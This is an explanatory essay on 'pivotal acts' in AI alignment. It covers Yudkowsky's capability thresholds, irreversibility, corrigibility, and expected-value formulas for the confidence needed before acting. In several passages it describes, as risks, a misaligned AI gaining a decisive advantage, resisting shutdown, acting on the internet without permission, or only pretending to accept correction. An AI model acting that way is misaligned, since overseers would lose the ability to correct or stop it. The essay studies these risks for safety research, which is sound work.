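# Irreversibility and the confidence in alignment that a pivotal act requires

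## Pivotal acts and the two capability thresholds

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals their developers intend. A misaligned system pursues other goals, and people may be unable to stop it if it is much more capable than they are.

A pivotal act is an action using powerful AI that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects, typically by preventing anyone from building a world-destroying AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the research nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), coined the term. MIRI once thought the most likely route to a good future was for a careful group to build a sufficiently powerful AI before others did, use it for a pivotal act that ended the immediate danger, and so give humanity time to work out the rest. This strategy depends on trusting the AI that carries out the act. If that AI is misaligned, there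 may be nobody able to correct the mistake, so a pivotal act seems to require more confidence in alignment than releasing an ordinary product does.

### What counts as a pivotal act

Yudkowsky's 2015 article *Pivotal act*, on the explanatory website Arbital, defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Yudkowsky calls the term guarded, meaning that he deliberately keeps the definition narrow because he expects people to stretch it. A researcher who learns that a project matters less than it seemed can nearly always find some chain of influence that makes it "relevant" to human survival. His example is a paper about robotic vehicles and unemployed truck drivers. Unemployment might slow economic growth, slower growth might make countries more hostile to one another, and hostility might make an AI arms race harder to prevent. Even if every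 link held, the paper would be one small influence among many.

Running uploaded researchers at high speed qualifies as a pivotal act. Suppose an AI with a restricted set of permitted activities builds a device that scans human brains, and its operators use the device to run fifty researchers as software at 10,000 times normal speed. The researchers would get about 27 years of working time for each day in the outside world. They would still have to solve the alignment problem, and they might fail. Yudkowsky counts the act as pivotal anyway, because the outcome would no longer depend on an equal-speed race with everyone else, and the researchers would have almost unlimited time to check their work. Curing cancer would do enormous good, but it does not qualify, because every developer would remain as able as before to build a dangerous AI and nobody would know any better how to make one safe.

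Yudkowsky also illustrates the distinction numerically, using a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any human; a red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is ruin. Humanity keeps dealing until an ace appears. A card that changes the aces still in the deck from 10 percent red to 90 percent red is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent is highly desirable but not pivotal. The threshold lies somewhere between a gain of one percentage point and a gain of eighty, and placing it is a matter of judgment. Yudkowsky lists borderline cases, including a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies.

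"Pivotal" originally covered catastrophes as well as victories, so an AI that destroyed the world had also brought about a pivotal event. This made it hard to ask how capable an AI must be to bring about the easiest pivotal event, because destroying the world is presumably much easier than saving it. By late 2021 researchers were using the term only for good events, and in November of that year a colleague revised the Arbital article to match, with Yudkowsky's agreement.

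People used the term more loosely as it spread. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), an essay on a discussion forum, dates the spread to MIRI's release of a series of conversations in 2021, and objects to applying the term to anything that delays advanced AI by a few years or decades. One reply to the essay was that a delay can qualify if somebody also has a plan for using the time. A six-year delay, for example, is enough if the plan reliably produces a good outcome within six years. According to AISafety.info's *What are "pivotal acts"?*, the term commonly covers any unilateral action meant to reduce the risk from AI significantly, so a human attack on a single AI laboratory might count, whereas Yudkowsky meant only acts that use powerful AI. His restriction is the one that matters for irreversibility, because people who act without an AI do not have to ask whether the AI is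 aligned.

### Why one safe system would not be enough

The case for a pivotal act rests on the number of developers. In September 2021, Yudkowsky discussed the prospects for alignment in writing with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful than he was about how hard the problem would prove. MIRI later published the conversation. Yudkowsky sketched a best case in which only a very few actors have artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with broadly human-like abilities or better) for the first three months to two years after it becomes possible. During that period they can agree not to scale their systems up to a lethal level. Afterwards too many others have AGI, and one of them will scale it to that level.

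He expects the technology to spread because chips are everywhere, algorithms keep improving, and researchers publish them. He estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. These figures are rough judgments without a model behind them, but his argument requires only that the interval between the leader and the others be short compared with the time it takes to solve alignment completely. Joint restraint by the leading developers would lengthen the interval, but he thinks it would not remove the time limit, because cheaper hardware and better software would bring weaker and weaker actors up to the same level unless progress in both stopped worldwide.

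Building only weak and harmless systems does not help either. Yudkowsky compares them to a sponge, which is perfectly safe but does nothing to stop a competitor from destroying the world six months later. Even a developer that has aligned its own system has not protected anyone from the next developer's system. To do that, it must use its AI for something large enough to stop the next developer, and it must act while few others have such AI.

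To show roughly how much capability a pivotal act requires, Yudkowsky usually gives the example of burning or melting all GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips on which developers train AI) with self-replicating machines of molecular size. He uses it as a mild overestimate of the power that a real pivotal act would take. In his discussion with Ngo, he said that it would be a poor choice of act, because the machines would have to work in the open world among countless complications, each of which would be one more thing to align. He thinks every act that is strong enough lies outside what politicians would now be willing to discuss, so naming one that he does not favor lets him talk about scale without having to defend a plan. But because he has kept his preferred act to himself, nobody else can check how much less capability it would need. AISafety.info describes another benchmark that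 MIRI's researchers use, in which an AI must produce two strawberries that are identical at the cellular level and then stop acting altogether.

A gentler possibility is a pivotal weak act, a task that an AI too weak to be dangerous could do and that would still prevent every other AI from destroying the world. Yudkowsky claims that no such act exists. If the task takes no more than human ability, people could do it today, but they evidently cannot, since the developers they would have to stop are about as capable as they are and do not want to be stopped. If it takes more than human ability, the AI must find solutions that people were not close to finding, and an AI that can do this is no longer weak enough to be safe. He adds that people have looked for a pivotal weak act without finding one. Andrew Critch quotes this passage as correct in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022),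 although he argues there and in *Pivotal act intentions* (2022) against any one laboratory planning to act for everybody.

The argument is weaker when the obstacle is a lack of labor than when it is a lack of insight. A million copies of a system no cleverer than a good engineer might finish in months what would take a human workforce decades. The argument needs a further premise to show that the copies together would be as dangerous as one much cleverer system. The failed search is also limited evidence, because a fairly small community conducted it.

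Some researchers reject the pivotal-act framing. In the discussion below *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, one commenter compared AI with a nuclear power plant, where most of the safety comes from many layers of protection and very little from heroic intervention. He also expected developers to find their own reasons to work on alignment, since aligned systems perform better, but he did not claim that this incentive would be enough. Another commenter replied that general facts about complex systems cannot show whether AI is an exception, and that he saw no smooth process leading from 2022 to a good future without some major, deliberate action. If many modest measures can add up to safety, nobody needs to meet the standard of confidence that a pivotal act demands. How high that standard is matters to those who think modest measures are not enough, and to any developer or government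 considering a pivotal act anyway.

### The two thresholds and the window between them

In an account of its strategy, MIRI (2017) concluded that the project that ends the period of acute danger should build a "minimal aligned AGI" with only the capability the task requires, because it expected every additional capability to make alignment substantially harder. Rob Bensinger of MIRI added a note to clarify that "minimal" referred only to capability and did not mean that minimal alignment would be enough.

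That advice implies two limits on capability. For simplicity, we represent how powerful a system is by a single number, its capability level. The *lower threshold* is the lowest level at which a system can carry out a pivotal act. The *upper threshold* is the highest level at which people can still rely on a system's alignment with the required confidence. The required confidence is the smallest probability of alignment at which acting now is better than the best alternative. The *window* is the range of levels between the two thresholds. If the upper threshold is below the lower one, the window is empty, because every system that people can trust enough is too weak to carry out a pivotal act.

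To use invented numbers, suppose capability runs from 0 to 100 and a system can first carry out a pivotal act at level 60. Suppose also that the probability developers can justifiably assign to alignment falls as capability rises.

| Capability level | Able to carry out a pivotal act? | Probability of alignment | Meets a 90 percent requirement? | Meets a 99 percent requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
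| 50 | No | 99% | Yes | Yes |
| 60 | Yes | 95% | Yes | No |
| 70 | Yes | 90% | Yes | No |
| 80 | Yes | 70% | No | No |

*Illustrative numbers, not estimates.*

If the required confidence is 90 percent, the upper threshold is 70 and the window runs from 60 to 70. If it is 99 percent, the upper threshold drops to 50 and the window is empty. The systems and the developers' knowledge of them are the same in both cases.

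The lower threshold depends on which act the developers choose. This is why Yudkowsky told Ngo that he wanted the least dangerous and most easily aligned act that would still suffice, and why Arbital treats the search for such an act as the central question about AI of limited scope. Ngo suggested using AI to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that this would require an AI that writes AI code and models human psychology in great detail, and he thought both tasks more dangerous than engineering molecular machines.

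Their disagreement also casts doubt on the assumption that capability is one number. Ngo thought it plausible that developers could build AIs that understand the world, or at least mathematics, far better than people do but are much less inclined to pursue goals in the world. If he is right, developers could raise the abilities a pivotal act needs without raising the danger as quickly, and the window would be wider than a single scale suggests. Yudkowsky answered that abilities generalize, so training a system to drive red cars very well, for example, also makes it nearly able to drive blue ones. He did say he would be extremely interested in any pivotal act that needed only a theorem-proving AI, though he knew of none.

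Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) describes a related "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but not yet capable enough, given people's countermeasures, to disempower humanity. The sweet spot's upper limit depends on what a system could do if it tried, whereas the window's upper threshold depends on how far people can trust it not to try, so a system may be inside the window but well beyond the sweet spot. Yudkowsky expects any AI that performs a pivotal act to be in this position, because it will be able to kill everyone and its builders will have to have designed it not to. He calls its first operation at that level of capability the first critical try, because a fatal failure would rule out a second.

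Opinions about where the thresholds lie have changed. In 2023 MIRI turned from technical research toward policy, after losing most of its hope that alignment research would succeed in time. MIRI (2026) holds that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, and points to widespread calls for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the same view in *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that it makes no difference whether well-meaning people build a superhuman AI first, because nobody now knows how to give such a system the goals its operators intend. If a pivotal act requires a superhuman AI, as Yudkowsky believes, the window is currently empty. Carlsmith is less categorical about his sweet spot; he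 doubts that people will clearly be able to benefit from it, especially for long.

These judgments leave open how much of the difficulty comes from irreversibility. Yudkowsky is pessimistic even by an undemanding standard, since he has said he would accept a pivotal AI with a less than fifty percent chance of killing over a billion people. Others may want to be much closer to certain, because nobody could undo a mistake. A stricter standard lowers the upper threshold but not the lower one, because carrying out the act still takes the same capability. The question is whether irreversibility pushes the upper threshold below the lower one, so that no AI is both strong enough to carry out a pivotal act and trustworthy enough for anyone to let it.

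## What is irreversible about a pivotal act

Whether irreversibility calls for a stricter standard of confidence depends on what people would be unable to undo. In a literal sense, every act is irreversible. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that time runs only one way, so someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working has lost the afternoon for good. He suggests that reversibility may be a matter of degree, and that it is more useful to ask how much it would cost to restore what people had and how long that would take. Deaths from air pollution are irreversible even by this standard, unlike the loss of a forest that people can replant at great expense.

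Reversibility also depends on whether people can undo an act's consequences. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper on AI systems that work with little supervision, recommends judging an undo by its consequences as well as by the command. Restoring an old version of a file does not retract a release that has already gone out, and canceling an operation does not delete data it has already copied. Calling a pivotal act irreversible therefore tells readers very little unless the claim specifies what people might want to undo, who could undo it, and how fast.

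### Four kinds of irreversibility

Alignment researchers worry most about losing the ability to correct the AI. A misaligned AI with enough power for a pivotal act could use that power against anyone who tried to shut it down. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith analyzes this problem in terms of a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines roughly as the ability to kill or disempower all humans if the AI tried. Once an AI has this ability, people's survival depends on what it chooses to do.

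He adds that people will not necessarily know when an AI has reached this point. The irreversible step may therefore come before the pivotal act, when the AI acquires the power, whether or not anyone has told it to begin. Yudkowsky's examples of a first critical try include an AI that gets onto the internet without permission and pays somebody to mix the ingredients for its first molecular machines. Carlsmith thinks people should spread power widely and improve defenses to try to keep any single AI from ever having a decisive advantage. A pivotal act does the opposite by deliberately giving one system a great deal of power.

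Even with a perfectly obedient AI, the operators may not be able to undo a pivotal act once it has begun. If they have the AI disable half of their rivals' data centers and then change their minds, the AI will stop when told to, but the rivals will already know what the operators intended and what the AI can do. Yudkowsky remarks that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning the world's GPUs, because people will notice.

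Some of those people will be governments with nuclear weapons. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They note that a state has a decisive advantage only if it can reduce the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level, which is technically very difficult. A half-finished act may leave the operators exposed to this retaliation. Governments that see such an advantage coming may also attack pre-emptively, even at the risk of nuclear war. These dangers don't depend on whether the AI is aligned, and people who sabotaged data centers by hand would face them too.

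A successful pivotal act may have a lasting political result. Whoever stops everyone else from building powerful AI also decides, at least for a while, who may build it and for what purpose. The operators might use a perfectly aligned AI badly, so other people would need confidence in the operators as well as in the AI. The operators could promise to give up control later, but Patell and Guest explain why outsiders would find such a promise hard to believe. A reputation for honesty matters less to a state that no longer needs anyone's goodwill. Spending heavily in advance to show good intentions proves little, because an aggressive state would spend just as much, having even more to gain from being left alone until it is dominant. Intentions can also change, as can the people in office. However, Patell and Guest think it far from clear that a decisive advantage is possible, and rivals might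 expect to catch up eventually. The duration of the winner's control is therefore much less certain than discussions of pivotal acts can make it sound.

Waiting can be irreversible too, because a rival may build a dangerous AI in the meantime. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that the date to watch is the point of no return, when people lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly. This may come years before an AI visibly controls anything. In one of his examples, that point has passed while a superhuman AI is still confined, because nobody knows how to align it, other developers are about to build their own, and there is too little time to persuade them not to.

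Unlike action, though, delay can leave the choice open. If nothing goes wrong during a month of waiting, the developers lose only the month and can still act afterwards, unless their lead has disappeared. A catastrophe during the delay would be irreversible, and the chance of one is the hazard of waiting.

Sunstein finds irreversible losses on both sides of climate policy as well. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, but money spent reducing emissions cannot be recovered either, and a country that replaces coal with nuclear power takes on other lasting risks. Irreversibility alone therefore favors neither acting nor waiting. The choice depends on how likely and how large the losses are on each side, and on what people could learn before they have to decide.

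### High stakes and single attempts

An irreversible loss need not be serious. Sunstein gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth, which never grows back but hardly justifies special precautions. People may also be able to recover from a terrible loss. Arbital describes a scenario in which robotic cars all malfunction at once and run over large numbers of pedestrians. The deaths are irreversible, but the failure is recoverable in the sense that the survivors can still find the fault, take the cars off the road, and build better ones. A misaligned AI that nobody could correct would be an unrecoverable failure, even if it killed fewer people at first.

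Sunstein's earlier article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes separate principles for irreversible and catastrophic harms. When a harm may be irreversible and regulators do not know its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later. When a harm may be catastrophic, they should take special precautions against the worst cases. A failed pivotal act could be both irreversible and catastrophic, so it is easy to attribute to irreversibility what is due to the size of the loss. Suppose that two failures each kill a million people, and that the second also leaves an uncorrectable AI in control. Irreversibility accounts for the additional loss in the second case, which is everything the survivors could otherwise have done with the future.

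Having only one attempt is a separate issue, and it does not by itself make failure likely. Carlsmith observes that anyone who sips from a new bottle of water has only one chance to be right that it contains no deadly poison, because a mistake would kill them. Nobody worries about this, because poison is so unlikely. People have also succeeded at difficult things on the first try, such as the moon landing, whose engineers had learned enough from less dangerous work that resembled the real mission.

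A first critical try is frightening, on this account, because of the further claim that experiments on weaker AI systems will not teach people enough about stronger ones. Yudkowsky holds that many problems will appear only at dangerous levels of capability. Carlsmith replies that people can still learn from research and from failures that do not kill everyone, for example by catching an AI that is trying to take over. One attempt may be all they need if they can learn enough this way, but otherwise the first is likely to fail, and the lack of a second matters a great deal.

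### Four hard cases

If a pivotal act burned the world's GPUs, chipmakers could replace them. If their factories survived, production could resume immediately, although restoring the world's stock would probably take years. If the factories burned too, their owners would first have to rebuild them, but they would still know how. The effect of a single burning would therefore be temporary. To make it permanent, the operators would have to leave machines in place to destroy new chips, and whether the effect could be reversed would then depend on whether those machines could be stopped. Replacing the chips would not repair relations with the countries that had lost them, or correct a misaligned AI that had used the delay to gain power.

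A temporary ban on AI training looks like the easiest case to reverse. Governments that impose a ban by law can lift it in a day, and training can resume as soon as developers have the staff and hardware. Governments cannot recover the medicines or other benefits that AI might have produced in the meantime, but they have not handed power to an AI. Arbital accepts temporary prevention by a limited AI as a possible pivotal act. That ban could have the same wording and end date, but lifting it would require the AI to stand down, and if the AI refused, a ban meant to last ten years might never end.

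The difficulty with the uploaded researchers is their speed. Their operators could pause the computer in seconds, and if they kept the data they could restart it later. But at 10,000 times normal speed, an operator who spent an hour deciding whether something was wrong would give the researchers about fourteen months to act. Pausing the computer also couldn't take back what other people had learned from the scans, and that knowledge could spread in days. Arbital's list of existential catastrophes includes a brain scan detailed enough to reveal how the cortex and cerebellum compute, because others could quickly use this knowledge to build a misaligned AI.

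An ordinary product release is usually the most reversible of these cases at first. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours, but if it has published the model's weights, the numbers that define it, it cannot recall the copies. Withdrawal becomes harder as other institutions reorganize around the product. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) describes how people who once made decisions become reviewers of a machine's proposals. They may remain responsible on paper, but it becomes difficult to say who is responsible in practice. After some years, a hospital or ministry may no longer have the staff to do the work without the system, and replacing them could take longer than the work can be left undone.

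The paper also models how small risks accumulate. If each of *N* actions independently has a probability *p* of contributing to an irreversible loss, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For illustration, if *p* is one in a million, a thousand actions carry a risk of about 0.1 percent and a million actions a risk of about 63 percent. Independence is doubtful, since copies of one model share its faults. Their failures would tend to cluster, so a loss would be less likely than the formula implies but could involve many systems at once.

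Kokotajlo describes a political version of the same process, in which fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that slowing down becomes politically impossible. This can happen without anyone deciding to pass the point of no return, whereas somebody can refuse to begin a pivotal act. But slow change allows more time for correction. Carlsmith points out that if two AIs seize power six months apart, people may have dealt with one before the other starts, whereas a gap of a few days might be too short. An ordinary release is therefore safer than a pivotal act only as long as people can still withdraw it and are willing to accept the losses from doing so.

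### Must a durable act also be uncorrectable?

The operators of a pivotal act want its effects to last, because an act that rivals could undo in a few weeks would protect people for only that long. But if the act is a mistake, the mistake may last just as long. Patell and Guest discuss a proposal in which making something last conflicts with being able to correct it. A state could try to reassure its rivals by building AI systems that always refuse to help destroy another country, and that help build new systems only if those will refuse as well. To make the guarantee last, developers would probably have to suppress their own ability to change the systems' goals, an ability many researchers think is needed to prevent accidents. The same technology could make badly chosen or malicious principles just as permanent.

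However, an act could be both durable and correctable if rivals could not undo it but someone else could. For example, several governments could jointly hold the power to end a ban that no single country could break. The protection also needs to last only until people can build powerful AI safely.

The philosopher William MacAskill hopes for a similar combination on a larger scale. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains that he mainly worries about a time after which the values that control what happens stop changing. He would prefer a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe but still free to debate its values. This would make safety durable while leaving most other things open to revision.

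Even if someone has the power to reverse the act, rivals may steal that power or threaten its holders, and the holders may decline to use it because they benefit from the act. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) counts the Roman dictatorship among history's successful examples of correctable authority. The Republic traditionally gave a dictator exceptional powers for at most six months. But Sulla took the office without a time limit after winning a civil war, and Caesar later took it for life. Sulla eventually resigned, but Rome had to depend on his willingness to do so.

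An AI strong enough for a pivotal act might put its operators in the same position. They would need it to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown even though it could resist them. *Cognitive Comparability* considers three ways to achieve this. The AI might genuinely value accepting correction, but ensuring that it does is itself the alignment problem. Its design might make resistance impossible, but nobody has demonstrated such a design at this level of capability. Or it might be too weak to resist, which contradicts the assumption that it is superintelligent. The paper also leaves open the possibility that an AI might reason its way to accepting correction because it saw the value of keeping people's trust.

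A pivotal act can therefore be both durable and correctable if the AI is corrigible. Corrigibility may demand less than complete alignment, since an AI with somewhat mistaken goals might still let people end the act. But the operators would have to be confident in advance that the AI was corrigible. If it had only pretended to accept correction, they might not find out until they tried to stop it.

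## The break-even confidence for acting

The confidence the operators would need depends on how good success would be, how bad failure would be, and what they could expect if they never acted. The calculation below combines these for a choice they make once, with no chance to learn more beforehand. Its numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

### Deriving the required confidence

Let a successful pivotal act be worth 1 and the complete loss of humanity's future be worth 0. The best alternative to acting is worth *V*, which is between 0 and 1. If the only possible outcomes are a good future and ruin, *V* is the probability of reaching the good future without the act. The alternative could be a treaty, a slower project, a safer use of the same AI, or doing nothing.

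A failed act leaves people worse off than the alternative would have, by an amount *k*, so failure is worth *V* − *k*. Suppose that the act succeeds if the AI is aligned and fails if it is not, and let *p* be the probability that it is aligned. The expected value of acting, which is the average of the two results weighted by their probabilities, is then

*p* + (1 − *p*)(*V* − *k*).

Acting is better than the alternative when this exceeds *V*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(1 − *V* + *k*) > *k*, and therefore

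*p* > *k* / (1 − *V* + *k*).

The right-hand side is the required confidence. Equivalently, acting is a bet in which the operators gain 1 − *V* if they succeed and lose *k* if they fail. They should act when the probability of success times the gain is larger than the probability of failure times the loss.

Suppose the alternative is worth 0.6. If failure is recoverable and the loss *k* is only 0.01, the required confidence is 0.01 / 0.41, or about 2.4 percent. The operators could reasonably try something that they expected to fail almost every time, because each failure would lose much less than the 0.4 they could gain. If failure would instead destroy everything, *k* is 0.6, and the required confidence is 0.6 / 1, or 60 percent. The AI and the task may be the same in both cases, and the required confidence differs only because of what people would have left after a failure.

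| Value of the best alternative (*V*) | Recoverable failure (*k* = 0.01) | Failure that destroys half the alternative's value | Total loss (*k* = *V*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (a nearly doomed world) | 1.1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 2.4% | 43% | 60% |
| 0.9 (a fairly safe world) | 9.1% | 82% | 90% |

*Required confidence. Illustrative numbers, not estimates.*

When failure is total, *k* equals *V* and the formula reduces to *p* > *V*. The operators should act if the AI is more likely to be aligned than the world is to survive without it. If the world has a 10 percent chance of surviving without the AI, they need to be more than 10 percent confident that it is aligned. If that chance is 90 percent, they need more than 90 percent confidence.

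Irreversibility therefore raises the confidence that a given act requires, but the requirement can still be low. An irreversible act in the nearly doomed world requires about as much confidence as a recoverable one in the fairly safe world. A recoverable act can even require more confidence than an irreversible one. If the alternative is worth 0.99, an act whose failure would lower that value by only 0.01 requires 50% confidence, because success would raise it by only 0.01.

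The Size of humanity's future does not affect how confident operators must be before acting, provided that not acting puts the same future at risk. If a thousand times as many people were going to live, the gain from success and the loss from failure would both grow a thousandfold, so the required confidence would stay the same. Requiring near certainty is reasonable when the future is nearly safe already, or when failure could be worse than losing it.

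Failure could be worse if, for example, a misaligned AI kept people alive in permanent misery. If that outcome were worth −1 and the alternative 0.6, *k* would be 1.6 and the required confidence 80 percent. As the worst outcome gets worse, the required confidence approaches 100 percent, even in a world with poor prospects.

The formula also sets the required confidence too low if acting with an aligned AI might still fail. Suppose the risks of retaliation and misuse reduce the average value of acting with an aligned AI to 0.8. If the alternative is worth 0.6 and acting with a misaligned AI is worth 0, the required confidence in alignment rises from 60 to 75 percent. If acting is worth no more than 0.6 even with an aligned AI, no degree of confidence in alignment can justify it.

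### Why Yudkowsky and Soares would accept even odds

Yudkowsky would accept a pivotal AI with a less than 50 percent chance of killing over a billion people because he thinks the chance of a good future without the act is far below 50 percent. If a misaligned AI would leave no chance of a good future, then 50 percent confidence in alignment is the break-even point only when the world has a 50 percent chance without the act. If that chance were 5 percent, an AI with even odds of being aligned would make a good future ten times as likely.

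He gives the 50 percent figure to correct readers who suppose that he wants mathematical proof of safety or perfect agreement with human values, not as a target. He thinks nearly all of the difficulty lies in making such an AI less than roughly certain to kill everybody, so he expects that developers who could do that could get the risk below 5 percent with only slightly more effort. The 50 percent figure is not his minimum either, since he describes the basic challenge as getting any significant chance that somebody survives.

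His figure also does not translate exactly into a probability of alignment, because some of the outcomes he counts as failures would be less bad than a total loss. An AI that killed a billion people and then stopped would have caused the worst disaster in history, but about seven billion others would still be alive and might keep most of their future.

Soares, MIRI's president, asks developers to imagine that they are about to launch an AGI and believe, with "at least 50% confidence", that it will carry out a pivotal act and end the period of danger well. He says it would be crazy to ask for a proof. The 50 percent applies to the whole undertaking, so if an aligned AI might fail at the task, the probability of alignment would have to be higher. He focuses on why the developers think they know the launch will go well, and none of the three kinds of justification he considers satisfies him.

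The belief that alignment is very hard leads some people both to ask for little confidence before acting and to be sure that nobody can have even that much. Suppose that the alternative to acting is to let a rival launch its own AI, and that the future then depends on whether that AI is aligned. In that case, *V* is the probability that the rival's AI is aligned, and the operators only need to be more confident that their own AI is aligned than that the rival's is. The harder alignment is, the lower both probabilities are. On this reasoning, a careful group should go first even if it is far from certain of success.

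But the advantage of going first may be tiny. If care raises the probability of alignment from 1 to 2 percent, the careful group passes the test but still has a 98 percent chance of ruining the future. If a third option had better prospects than an unrestricted race, the operators would have to compare the act with that option instead. For example, if the worldwide ban on advanced AI that Yudkowsky and Soares now want had a 30 percent chance of leading to a good future, the required confidence would be 30 percent, however poor the prospects of the race.

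Someone who thinks the world has a 90 percent chance of surviving without a pivotal act should refuse one that is as likely to fail as to succeed, because it would cut that chance to 50 percent. This person may care about survival as much as Yudkowsky does and be no more cautious by temperament. Researchers who expect many modest safety measures to add up have a reason to set *V* high, and so to demand more confidence than Yudkowsky does.

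Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, describes a case where the alternative to taking a risk is about as good as it could be. A taxi driver offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline, although a 99 percent chance of success would seem very high in discussions of pivotal acts. If the passengers have forty years left to live and value all their time equally, five minutes is about one part in four million of what they would risk, so they should refuse unless the risk of a fatal crash is below roughly one in four million.

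Disagreement about *V* is a problem because one group can act on behalf of everyone else. Suppose three developers each have an AI with a 50 percent chance of being aligned, but they estimate *V*, the world's chances without a pivotal act, at 30, 60, and 90 percent. Only the most pessimistic developer has a reason to act, but the result would also affect the other two and could kill them.

### Bostrom's go/no-go model

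In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) arrives at a much lower required confidence for a different decision, whether to launch superintelligence. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, so not building it is not safe for people now alive. He thinks launching it is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

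His simplest model offers a choice between launching immediately and never launching. Without superintelligence, people now alive have an average of about 40 years left, which is roughly the difference between global life expectancy and the median age. After a successful launch, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

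(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97 percent.

This applies the earlier formula to particular numbers. If a successful launch is worth 1, never launching is worth 40 / 1,400, or about 0.03. A failed launch kills everyone and is worth 0, so the required confidence is also about 3 percent. It is this low, even though everyone's death is completely irreversible, because never launching is worth so little by this measure.

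Bostrom also gives a general version that allows for the quality of life. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the annual risks of death before and after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of life before and after. Launching is better when

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁) / (*q*₁*m*₀).

If life after the launch is twice as good as now, the break-even risk rises from 97.1 to 98.6 percent. If success adds only 20 years of life at its present quality, the break-even risk falls to 33.3 percent, so the required confidence is 66.7 percent. The 97.1 percent figure is so high mostly because the model assumes that superintelligence would more or less cure aging.

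The required confidence of 3 percent also depends on treating a year of life in the distant future as equal to a year now. People may care less about benefits simply because they come later. With a constant annual risk of death *m* and a discount rate *r*, the present value of a person's remaining years is 1 / (*m* + *r*). At a discount rate of 3 percent, 40 expected years are worth about 18 and 1,400 are worth about 33. Discounting alone therefore raises the required confidence from 3 percent to about 56 percent. Bostrom's results at this rate agree. He finds that if AI will never become safer, it is best to launch at once when the risk is 20 percent and never to launch when it is 50 percent.

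People may also value each additional year less as their lives get longer. Bostrom says few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, although it would leave their life expectancy unchanged. Without discounting, a typical figure for this kind of caution from health economics would raise the required confidence in the go/no-go choice only from about 3 to about 7 percent, so discounting matters much more.

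The required confidence also depends on how long a person has left to live. At the 3 percent discount rate, the same arithmetic gives about 20 percent for someone with 8 years left and about 69 percent for someone with 70. A launch at 50 percent confidence would therefore be a good bet for many old people but a bad one for the young. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick have more reason than the young and healthy to favor an early launch.

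### The dispute about the model

In the discussion below the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that it would be highly misleading to read his model as claiming that a 97 percent risk is acceptable, since it shows only that launching would increase life expectancy under the stated assumptions. He also wrote in the paper's conclusion that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. However, he headed his table of break-even risks "Acceptable AI-risk", which makes the misreading understandable. His later models, which let developers delay the launch and test the system, often favor a short pause once the system is ready.

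In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds the disclaimers inadequate. He accuses Bostrom of encouraging people to rush toward superintelligence while leaving himself a way to retreat, because Bostrom can answer any objection by saying he was only working out what follows from one moral perspective. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for which perspectives they publish first, especially when the analysis they postpone might come too late. In the forum discussion, Bostrom replied to similar complaints that he would not defend the perspective as correct, but that it may form part of a more plausible view, and that it helps to examine the parts one at a time.

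Häggström also objects that the model measures how long and how well people live, when many of them want other things. He guesses that most ordinary people would turn down a thousand years of life if it came with a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030, though he cites no survey. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a related point in the forum discussion. He said that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand, and that the calculation leaves most of this out. A patient considering surgery can weigh such things for herself. Bostrom answered that the patient would still make the final decision, and that working out the trade-offs helps her make it.

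But Häggström complains that nobody has asked the patient in this case. He thinks a solid majority of people on Earth should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, though he does not insist on unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Consent is a separate requirement from confidence. A developer might be justifiably 99 percent sure that its AI was aligned and still have no authority to take the remaining 1 percent risk with other people's lives. Consent would be especially hard to get for a pivotal act, because the operators could not hold a worldwide vote without warning the rivals they meant to stop.

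Other readers thought the choice between launching now and never launching left out better alternatives, such as putting more effort into ordinary research on aging or building AI tools for medicine that lack the general abilities and independence of a superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress against aging would be a good reason to wait longer, but observed that it has been slow so far. Such progress would raise *V* in the formula. If people could expect to live 700 years without superintelligence, the required confidence would be 50 percent instead of 3 percent.

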